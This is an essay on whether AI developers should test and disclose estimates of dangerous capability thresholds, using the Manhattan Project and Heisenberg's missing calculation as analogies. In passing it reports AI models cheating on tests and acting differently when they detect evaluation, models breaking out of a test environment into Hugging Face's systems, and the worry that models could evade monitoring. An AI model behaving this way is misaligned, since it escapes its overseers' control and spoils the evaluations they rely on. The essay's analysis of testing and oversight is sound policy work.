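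The German army had decided to give up its uranium project before the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942, but physicists at Los Alamos still felt, or at least suspected, that they were in a race with Heisenberg. The lack of a critical mass calculation in the German reports could not have reassured them, because the reports were secret and outsiders could not tell whether they included one.

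Heisenberg's one chance to reassure the other side was his conversation with Bohr in 1941. Gottstein writes that Heisenberg was deliberately obscure, because telling Bohr about the German programme could have counted as treason, and that he later regretted not being more direct. If Heisenberg did come to propose restraint, Bohr understood him to mean the opposite.

### When a redaction gives the news away

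AI companies can misread one another in similar ways. An outsider cannot tell whether a company with an unreleased model is using it heavily in-house or not at all. A company that quietly slowed down would therefore do little to relieve the competitive pressure that AI leaders have described. When a company stops publishing on a subject, its silence is also harder to interpret than the American physicists' silence was in 1940, because the company has an ordinary commercial reason for it, like the one Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's study.

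Redactions are easier to interpret if a company uses them only for bad news. Suppose a company tests 100 models over several years, and 20 cross a threshold for dangerous abilities. Suppose readers also know roughly how often this happens and how the company decides what to redact.

| What the company redacts | Results redacted | Models over the threshold among them | What a reader should conclude from a redaction |
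|---|---|---|---|
| Only results over the threshold | 20 | 20 | The model has certainly crossed |
| Those, and half of the others | 60 | 20 | There is a one in three chance that it has crossed |
| All results | 100 | 20 | There is a one in five chance, the same as before |

Under the first policy, redacting the result is as informative as publishing it. To hide the bad news completely, the company would also have to redact all 80 reassuring results, and the public would lose the evidence that those models were safe. The middle policy withholds half of the reassuring results but only partly hides the bad news.

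The Frontier Model Forum's advice to disclose less about models that have crossed a threshold avoids most of this problem, as long as developers still publish the general finding that a model has crossed. The redactions then hide only the details that could help an attacker. If a developer also withheld the general finding, but only for dangerous models, readers could infer it from the silence.

Readers also judge a redaction by earlier ones. People who know that the unpublished parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report were in two cases less reassuring than the published text may reasonably suspect the next redaction, even if it covers only a trade secret. An outside reviewer who has read both versions can say whether the suspicion is fair. The descriptions of redactions that California requires also help, but only if they are honest.

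All of this assumes that readers know a result exists. A redaction shows them that it does, but a report that leaves out the subject does not. Suppose the developer in the example tested a random half of its models and published the 40 good results without mentioning the other 60 models. Those 60 would include 10 it knew to be dangerous, 10 dangerous ones it had never tested, and 40 safe ones it had never tested. A reader could then put the chance that any one of the 60 was dangerous at only one in three. A company that wants to hide bad news therefore has a reason to leave some of its models untested.

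## When a developer does not measure

An AI developer comes closest to repeating Heisenberg's missing calculation when it neither tests a model for a dangerous ability nor forecasts when a later model will have it. In 1940, the missing calculation could have kept Germany from starting on a bomb. But the AI developer is building the model anyway, so skipping the tests and forecasts usually removes a reason to be careful with it.

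### What happens without the number

Germany could have acquired a uranium bomb only by deciding to build one, not as a by-product of other work. A figure for the critical mass could have informed that decision.

An AI developer has already decided to build more capable general models because customers will pay for them, and dangerous abilities can come with the useful ones. A model that gets better at finding flaws in its user's software also gets better at finding them in other people's. It can cross a capability threshold without anyone at the company knowing where that threshold lies. An estimate of the threshold matters later, when the company chooses its safeguards. Without one, the company still builds the model but has no finding that obliges it to apply the stronger safeguards.

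The comparison with 1940 works better for abilities that a model gains only through deliberate training. A company that never asks how good a specialised biology model could become may never build one. Forecasts can also resemble the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, since a prediction that AI will soon automate research might persuade a government or an investor to spend far more on AI. But leading companies already make such predictions to their investors, as Anthropic did in November 2026, so one developer's silence would reduce that spending only slightly.

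### Igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's scientists were in much the same position as an AI developer, because they were already building the bomb and needed to know what could go wrong. Some of them worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that no experiment could have settled the question, because a bad result would have left no one to observe it. But physicists understood the processes involved well enough to calculate an answer, and it was reassuring.

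Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. Where the data were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greatest. They still concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started", according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They wrote the report a year after the first bomb test, so it may not match the calculations scientists relied on then.

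Accounts differ on how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. In 1976 Bethe denied that there was ever such a probability and called ignition "simply impossible". AI Impacts thinks Buck was probably right, because Compton never disputed her account. His silence is weak evidence, since people often leave errors about themselves uncorrected.

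The calculation was valuable because it could have changed what the scientists did, although it did not. Without it, they would have had to choose between risking everyone's lives and abandoning the test over a danger that did not exist. AI researchers have no agreed method for a calculation like this. At the end of 2023, AI Impacts found experts whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranged from about 1 per cent to near certainty.

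### Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project's uranium plant at Oak Ridge faced a more immediate danger. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, tells the story in *Los Alamos From Below*. The army wanted to keep all information about the bomb at Los Alamos, so most people at Oak Ridge did not know what they were producing. They also had trouble measuring how much uranium 235 their samples contained. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to help, over the army's objections. He saw workers moving a container of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. They said they did, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

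If too much purified uranium collected in one place, it could start a chain reaction whose radiation could kill people nearby. Army officers knew roughly how much material a bomb needed, expected the plant never to hold that much, and concluded that the plant was safe. But the critical mass depends on the conditions, and under some of the conditions in the plant, far less uranium than a bomb needed was dangerous.

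Oppenheimer asked two groups at Los Alamos to work out what would be safe, and sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found the plant in an even worse state than Segrè had reported. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The staff then formed groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

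Feynman was a gifted storyteller and is the hero of this story, so he may have embellished some details. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. The claim that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention is his own judgement.

For workers already handling uranium, the critical mass was a safety limit, and not knowing it made them no safer. AI developers are more like those workers than like a government considering whether to build a bomb.

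Developers can also repeat the army's mistake by relying on a measurement made under the wrong conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt. The first score was accurate, but a developer that had treated it as a safety limit would have been badly wrong.

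### Ignorance that restrains and ignorance that excuses

*Homo Ignorans* (2016), by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel, called attention to how often people prefer not to know something. It defines deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. Someone at risk of an incurable inherited disease may refuse a genetic test for fear of the result. An orchestra may have candidates play behind a screen so that the jury cannot favour anyone. A company may avoid looking for a defect in its product so that nobody can blame it for having known. Heisenberg's omission fits the definition only if he made a conscious choice, and the surviving evidence does not establish that he did.

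The orchestra's jurors cannot favour a friend because they do not know who is playing. Their ignorance restrains them, whereas the company's ignorance excuses it from repairing a product it goes on selling. If Heisenberg had refused to calculate the critical mass, he would have done so to restrain the army, which needed the figure to plan a bomb. A developer that does not test its models is usually more like the company, because it goes on training and selling them.

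Ignorance can also restrain a developer, if the developer must treat an untested model as dangerous. Biologists adopted a similar rule in 1974, when they could not tell whether combining the DNA of different organisms might create deadly germs. As AI Impacts recounts, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, and they complied until a conference agreed on guidelines the following year. Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data. The biologists had not chosen to be ignorant, unlike a developer that chooses not to measure.

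According to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, OpenAI paused work on its unreleased model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber ability in its framework. The company moved Astra into isolated testing and promised an outside evaluation. But a company has to examine a model's abilities before it can have specific doubts about them. If only companies with such doubts have to be cautious, those that never examine their models have an advantage.

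### Missing, late and weak tests

Some of the gaps begin with the choice of what to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies' published policies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The policies concentrate on a few familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. All the companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A danger missing from these policies may go unmeasured without anyone choosing to ignore it, much as most physicists before 1940 never asked about pure uranium 235.

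A developer can also list a category of risk without publishing a result for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out risk tiers for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. The company promised to place each new model in a tier for each danger, and the tier determines the safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its major releases since issuing the framework, including GPT-6 Astra in September.

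OpenAI said it was confident that it was complying with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber ability, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned loss-of-control tiers privately, so the complaint does not prove that nobody made the assessment. Still, it was odd for OpenAI to publish no tier for loss of control two months after disclosing that its models had broken out of a test environment.

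The same uncertainty affects the figures for China. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and many of the 857 may have been minor variants that nobody thought needed a separate test. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a model was tested, so they cannot use these figures to estimate how often Chinese developers skip testing.

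Where outside testers do get access, they often have too little time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several groups often have to share one connection to the model with capped usage, so they may not be able to finish a large test before release. Tests that are hard enough for current models are also expensive to run. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes many of these problems to the arrangement being voluntary, because testers who depend on a company for access "have to stay on their good side".

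Models are also becoming harder to measure. Chan said that they increasingly cheat on tests and notice when they are being evaluated, so evaluators have to guess how a model would behave when it did not expect an evaluation. Many models now score too highly on routine cyber tests for the results to distinguish them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, adds that tests of a single AI agent cannot always predict how a group will behave.

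Short tests just before release are especially risky because dangerous abilities may appear with little warning. Developers often look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be too small for anyone to notice in time, or that both may appear at once. They argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If so, tests are more reliable for showing that a model needs safeguards than for showing that it doesn't, and a developer that skips them gives up that more reliable use.

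### Reasons not to run a test

A test can require evaluators to obtain something dangerous. EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder version of a popular cyber test, in which models would exploit serious software flaws that nobody had yet made public. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have had to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would have saved the money, but it could have produced methods of attack that did not exist before the test.

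The test itself can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Evaluators may also have to retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which creates a version more useful to a thief than the original.

A good test can also speed up the development of the ability it measures. Engineers who want to make a model better at hacking can use a safety test to tell whether their latest change helped. If companies compare their scores, they may try to raise a number that was meant as a warning. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that very high scores may mean companies are training on the tests. Knowing a critical mass does not create this problem, because it does not give physicists a score they can keep trying to raise.

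These are good arguments against careless testing, but evaluators can reduce most of the dangers without giving up the estimate. They can replace hazardous steps with harmless ones, and stop as soon as a model has shown enough ability to require stronger safeguards. They can run the model on isolated computers and delete any version they retrained for the test. The company can share the scores only with the people who decide on safeguards, not with the teams that train the next model. These limits make a test less accurate, since a model may perform differently on a harmless substitute than on the real task.

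Isolation may also fail. Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, thinks a capable model with bad aims could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. But a company that cannot contain a model during a test cannot safely use it for ordinary work either, so cancelling the test does not remove the danger. Asking a model to attack something makes an attack more likely, which is a reason to test earlier in training, while the model is weaker.

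A developer has the strongest case for not measuring when a test would create a dangerous method and no result could change what the developer does. For example, a developer that already applies its strongest safeguards to a model may learn little of use from a hazardous test that could only confirm that the model needs them.

### When an estimate changes a decision

An estimate is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change the decision. The German army's rough figure of February 1942 changed nothing, because no bomb could have met the army's deadline. By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after assessing it in September 2026, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.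 The assessment concerned the model's behaviour more than its abilities, but a capability test can affect a release in the same way.

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability. Its developer can release it at once, or first spend time and money on safeguards that would prevent the harm. The numbers in this example are invented and include the benefits and harms to everyone.

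| Decision | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 10 | −50 |
| Release with safeguards | 3 | 3 |

Without a test, releasing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Adding safeguards is worth 3, so a developer that knew nothing more would release at once.

Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. It will raise an alarm 17 per cent of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10 to 47 per cent, and releasing at once would be worth about −18, so the developer should add safeguards. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, and the developer should release at once. Following the test is worth 7.6 on average, 3.6 more than deciding without it.

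The gain from testing also limits how much danger from the test itself is acceptable. Releasing a dangerous model does 60 units of harm, the difference between 10 and −50. If a test that went wrong did as much harm, testing would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of it going wrong was below about 6 per cent. If a rushed test caught only 30 per cent of dangerous models, the gain would fall from 3.6 to about 1, and the acceptable chance to about 1.6 per cent.

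The developer may see the decision differently, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose the developer receives all the benefits but bears only a fifth of the harm. Its net loss from releasing a dangerous model is then 2 instead of 50.

| Policy | Average for everyone | Average for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once without a test | 4 | 8.8 |
| Always add safeguards | 3 | 3 |
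| Test, and add safeguards after an alarm | 7.6 | 8.6 |

Testing is clearly the best policy for everyone taken together, but the developer is slightly better off not knowing. If it were allowed to ignore an alarm, it would, so the test would be no use to it. If its framework or the law requires safeguards after an alarm, the test makes it worse off. A rule that applies only after an alarm can therefore discourage the developer from testing.

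Requiring safeguards for every untested model would reverse this incentive. The developer would get 3 without a test and 8.6 with one, so it would want to test. It would do best, at 8.8, with a test that never raised an alarm, so someone outside the company would have to check that the test was good enough. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, called for this kind of independent oversight after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Outside testers are poorly placed to tell a company that its test is too easy as long as they need its goodwill to get access.

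## Arguments for and against withholding threshold estimates

A developer that has estimated a threshold must still decide who should see the estimate. Keeping it secret does less damage than never making it, because the developer's own staff can still use it to choose safeguards.

1. Publishing the estimate would help malicious users or rival developers.
2. They would not soon learn the same thing in another way.
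3. Secrecy gains more than defenders, regulators and the public lose by it.

All three conditions have to hold for the same estimate. It might be worth hiding a forecast from a rival that could not have made it, but hiding a test result for a model that anyone can download achieves almost nothing.

### Whether publication helps the wrong people

Much of the vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom notes that most people presume knowledge is good to uncover and spread, then sorts the exceptions into types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out that an idea matters, even if the idea is already known.

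A threshold estimate alone poses little data hazard, because someone who reads that a model is close to a threshold for cyberattacks does not learn a method of attack. The evidence behind the estimate may well contain one, but the developer can leave that out. The idea of using a model for cyberattacks is not new either, after years of public warnings. The remaining concern is the attention hazard, since a would-be attacker can learn from the estimate which model to try, and a rival can learn which abilities are within reach.

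Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, addressed this kind of hazard in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covered information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Staff classed each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with particular groups. Any new technical project that might conceivably make AI more capable had to start as secret. Employees were not even to reveal the company's interest in a training technique that others had already published, because that might draw attention to the technique.

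To limit leaks, Conjecture kept a written list of the people who knew each secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone on its list and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. But Conjecture did not want its staff to pretend that they had no secrets. If asked, they were to say that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

Anthropic had a similar concern. In a 2023 statement cited by Wasil and colleagues, it said it rarely published its work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress.

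These policies were mainly about ways of making models more capable, so they support withholding a threshold estimate only by analogy. A rival can start using a faster training technique as soon as it learns of it, but a rival that learns how close another company's model is to a threshold still has to work out how to build a similar model.

Withholding estimates would also prevent much less unwanted attention now than in 2022, when a hint that powerful AI was near might have drawn in new companies and investors. By late 2026 the leading developers were telling investors about such progress themselves, and California and the European Union required them to publish some of their safety work. Anthropic now publishes long risk reports, though it still redacts details that could help competitors. Companies still have good reason to keep their methods secret.

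Paul Christiano, whose research centre set up the testing team that became METR, challenged the worry about rivals in 2023. He argued for publishing evaluation tasks, test results and detailed descriptions of what AI agents could and could not do. He accepted that this would speed up AI somewhat, but thought the effect was smaller than many people feared. In his view, people who build models already know from experience what the models can do, so publication would mostly inform outsiders. He also argued that the most enthusiastic developers are already short of chips, money and trained staff, which limits how much extra enthusiasm can speed them up.

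Christiano also thought that the speed-up would be partly offset later, because developers who made the easy improvements to AI agents now would have fewer left to make. He guessed that gaining a day of progress now would slow later progress by half a day. He also guessed that an extra day later would be about twice as valuable as one now, because safety researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. On these figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now.

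He acknowledged that those figures are guesses, and one of his reasons for being relaxed about faster agents has not held up well. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed a serious tendency to game their goals, but current models already cheat on tests. His argument was also mostly about AI systems taking control from humans, and it is weaker for malicious users, who may have no inside knowledge of models.

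How much an estimate helps a malicious user depends on whether they can access the model. If the model is available and poorly safeguarded, the user can rely on the estimate to choose it. If the model is unreleased, the user would have to steal it first, although a published estimate might make it a more attractive target. Rivals mostly learn how far ahead or behind they are, which can make them more or less careful.

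### Whether secrecy would last

Other groups can reproduce many results quickly, so in a crowded field, withholding one may delay its discovery by only days or weeks. Christiano gave the early example of asking a language model to write out its reasoning step by step, which makes it better at many problems. Several people discovered this technique independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before the company trained the model.

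Supporters of withholding reply that even a short delay can be valuable if someone uses it. A company that finds a way around its own safeguards may need only a few weeks to fix the weakness, and should not publish it before then. Withholding most plausibly delays discovery by others when a model is unreleased, because outsiders cannot test it.

Wasil and colleagues point out that a company can publish a secret later but cannot take back a disclosure, which also favours waiting. But withholding is reversible only while the people who need the information still have time to act on it. If a developer publishes its forecast only after an attack, a hospital can no longer use it to prepare for that attack.

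### What defenders and regulators would lose

Christiano thought the benefits of publishing information about capabilities were perhaps five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress, though he called this a wild guess. He argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on protecting them from theft, and that even cautious developers can make bad decisions, for example by assuming a model cannot tell a test from real use. He also thought governments were likely to respond late if they didn't know what AI can do.

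Regulators can be misled when companies keep their computing figures secret. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed on 4 December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had assumed much more. California's law uses the same number to decide which developers have to meet its main requirements. Legislators who use computing power to identify dangerous models could therefore miss some of the most capable ones, and they could not have known this before the figures were disclosed.

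People who favour openness often point to software security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker, wait for a fix and then publish, which gives users a reason to install the fix and helps other programmers avoid the mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that AI researchers have borrowed conclusions from this field too readily. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery independently. Disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that nobody can assume the same of AI research.

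Their warning applies more to some disclosures than to others. A bank that learns that AI models will soon be good at exploiting software flaws can repair its systems faster. A new biological threat may have no such quick fix, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing an update. This is a strong reason not to publish the details of an attack, but also a reason to tell defenders early that a dangerous ability is coming, because slow defences need the most notice. An attacker cannot use a forecast directly, as they could a software flaw.

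A supporter of secrecy can answer that the developer could share the forecast privately with governments and vaccine makers. This would preserve much of the benefit, at least if the developer chose the right recipients and they acted. But the public would be unable to see whether the recipients had acted. The developer might also leave out smaller companies, hospitals and foreign governments, although they would face the same danger.

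### How knowing the score changes a race

Rivals may cut corners on safety because they think they are losing, or because they know that the race is close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied this problem with a mathematical model in which developers can give up some safety to improve their chances of winning. They built on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the developer that puts more into capability always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. The newer model relaxes both assumptions. Its main variables are:

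- **Capability**, how strong each developer is.
- **Safety**, how much each developer gives up in speed to lower the risk of disaster.
- **Information**, whether capabilities are unknown, known only to each developer about itself, or public.
- **Decisiveness**, how strongly capability determines who wins. At zero, each developer has the same chance whatever it does.
- **Safety-sharing**, how much the loser's precautions also affect the risk.

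When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that developers gain too little from taking risks, so the race is safe whether or not capabilities are public. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when each developer knows only its own capability, and becomes most dangerous with public information only once decisiveness is high.

A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two developers compete, and each cares only about winning without a disaster. A developer's strength equals its capability, multiplied by 1.25 if it cuts corners. If the two strengths are A and B and decisiveness is d, the first developer wins with probability

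A^d / (A^d + B^d)

If the winner has cut corners, there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster. The table shows the chance of winning safely that a developer would calculate from its beliefs about a careful rival.

| Belief about the rival | d = 2, careful | d = 2, cutting corners | d = 4, careful | d = 4, cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as capable | 20% | 21% | 6% | 10% |
| Equally capable | 50% | 46% | 50% | 53% |
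| Half as capable | 80% | 65% | 94% | 73% |

Suppose the two developers are equally capable. When d is 2, a developer cuts corners only if it thinks it is well behind. If both keep their capabilities secret and each fears the other is twice as capable, both cut corners and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If they published their capabilities, both would be careful.

When d is 4, publication can be harmful. If each developer wrongly believes it is well ahead, both are careful. Once they learn they are equal, each does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. Each then has a 37.5 per cent chance of winning safely, compared with 50 per cent if both had stayed careful.

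The effect of publication also depends on the developers' actual capabilities. If one developer is twice as capable as the other, telling the weaker one would make it cut corners even when d is 2. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

They also found that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser can cause a disaster too. Each developer then benefits less from its own precautions, so it has less reason to take them. Weaker developers become more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the added danger.

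A small lead in AI development does not look decisive so far. The leading companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic solved the same famous problem within days. This favours publishing how capable models are. That could change if AI takes over most AI research, because a company with a small lead might then use it to pull further ahead. Estimates of how close a company is to automating its research would then be the most dangerous ones to share with rivals, and they are also the ones outsiders cannot reproduce.

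### The exchange over perplexity

Companies cannot agree to slow down together unless they agree on what to measure. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei left that question open when he called in September for AI companies to pace themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reason to want an answer. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he thought no company understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

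On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's own figures. A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

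A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own source code.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki expected models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. This threshold estimate is unusual because he did not know what the capabilities would be, and he said that developers might not be testing for them yet. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

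Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they wanted developers to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Anthropic did so on 4 December, and its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure had led a close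 rival to publish too, and neither company had to reveal how it trains its models. The case for withholding does not account for this kind of response.

Kaplan agreed that perplexity was useful for research but thought it was a poor basis for a limit. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it learns from feedback on tasks such as writing code. Perplexity measures only pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's perplexity figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

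| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ greatly in ability despite having almost the same log-perplexity. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal reports the same pattern for three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, which had nearly identical log-perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

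凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes two further objections from Kaplan. A company could change its training to make its perplexity look worse while keeping the model just as capable, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Companies held back in pretraining would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

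Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose over time about half as fast (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent) as those of the best open-weight models. If the leading closed models behave the same way, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. This is uncertain because companies under such a limit would have more reason to improve other parts of training. Still, halving the speed would be a large effect for a measure with such obvious gaps.

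Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models both assign a passage a total log-probability of −90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, so the second appears to have reached the range that Pachocki was worried about. OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this example.

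A bigger difficulty is that the companies tested their models on different texts. Kaplan warned that readers should compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. OpenAI used its private source code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement even with access to the models. A shared public text would not work for long, because developers might train on it and make their models look better at prediction. An independent body could instead keep a secret text and run every company's models on it. It would also need to see training records, because it could not tell from the final score alone whether a company had worsened the result on purpose.

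Kaplan proposed tracking how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, instead of setting a single limit on perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that monitoring and AI's share in building new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. These measures are closer to the dangers, but outsiders would find them even harder to check. Kaplan therefore also proposed that independent auditors work inside the companies.

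The measures could support another of Amodei's proposals, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new, more advanced model for their own AI research. Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. Without auditors, a competitor would have to take the company's word for both the delay and the waiting period. An agreement to slow down therefore requires companies to give up some secrecy, at least with whoever checks their compliance.

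### Who should see which estimate

The table compares the likely results of four disclosure choices for four kinds of estimate.

| Estimate | Full publication | Tiered disclosure | Delayed release | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold lies | Anyone can hold the company to it | Only insiders can notice a change | The company can move it unobserved in the meantime | Nobody outside can hold the company to it |
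| How close a released model is | Defenders get a warning, and attackers learn which model to try | The public gets the finding, and experts get the evidence | The company has time to fix a weakness | Attackers may find out before defenders do |
| How close an unreleased model is | Rivals learn the company's lead, and thieves learn what is worth stealing | Auditors can check what nobody else can test | The public learns after the company has made its decisions | Only the company knows |
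| When a model will cross the threshold | Everyone has time to prepare, including rivals and attackers | Chosen defenders can prepare | The warning loses value as the date approaches | Defenders have to make their own forecast |

Full publication is best for the location of the threshold, which is the least risky of the four to disclose. For a released model, the public should normally get the general finding, with hazardous evidence reserved for people who can check it or defend against the danger. A short delay makes sense while the developer fixes a particular weakness.

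An unreleased model is a harder case because a precise figure might help the company's rivals, particularly if it concerns automated research. But if the company says nothing, it is the only judge of its own safety. The best compromise seems to be to give the figure to auditors and the government, and tell the public whether the model has crossed the threshold. For forecasts, the public needs at least a rough range of dates, since people outside any list of trusted experts will also have to prepare. The company could withhold the internal data behind the range.

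Companies can also delay publication for reasons other than safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Such an embargo may make commercial sense, but it would be a poor way to handle a finding that a model is dangerous.

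If a company publishes something that helps an attacker, or withholds a warning that would have let people prepare, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The company mainly risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas publishing can immediately reduce its sales and its lead over competitors. It therefore has a reason to overestimate the danger of publishing.

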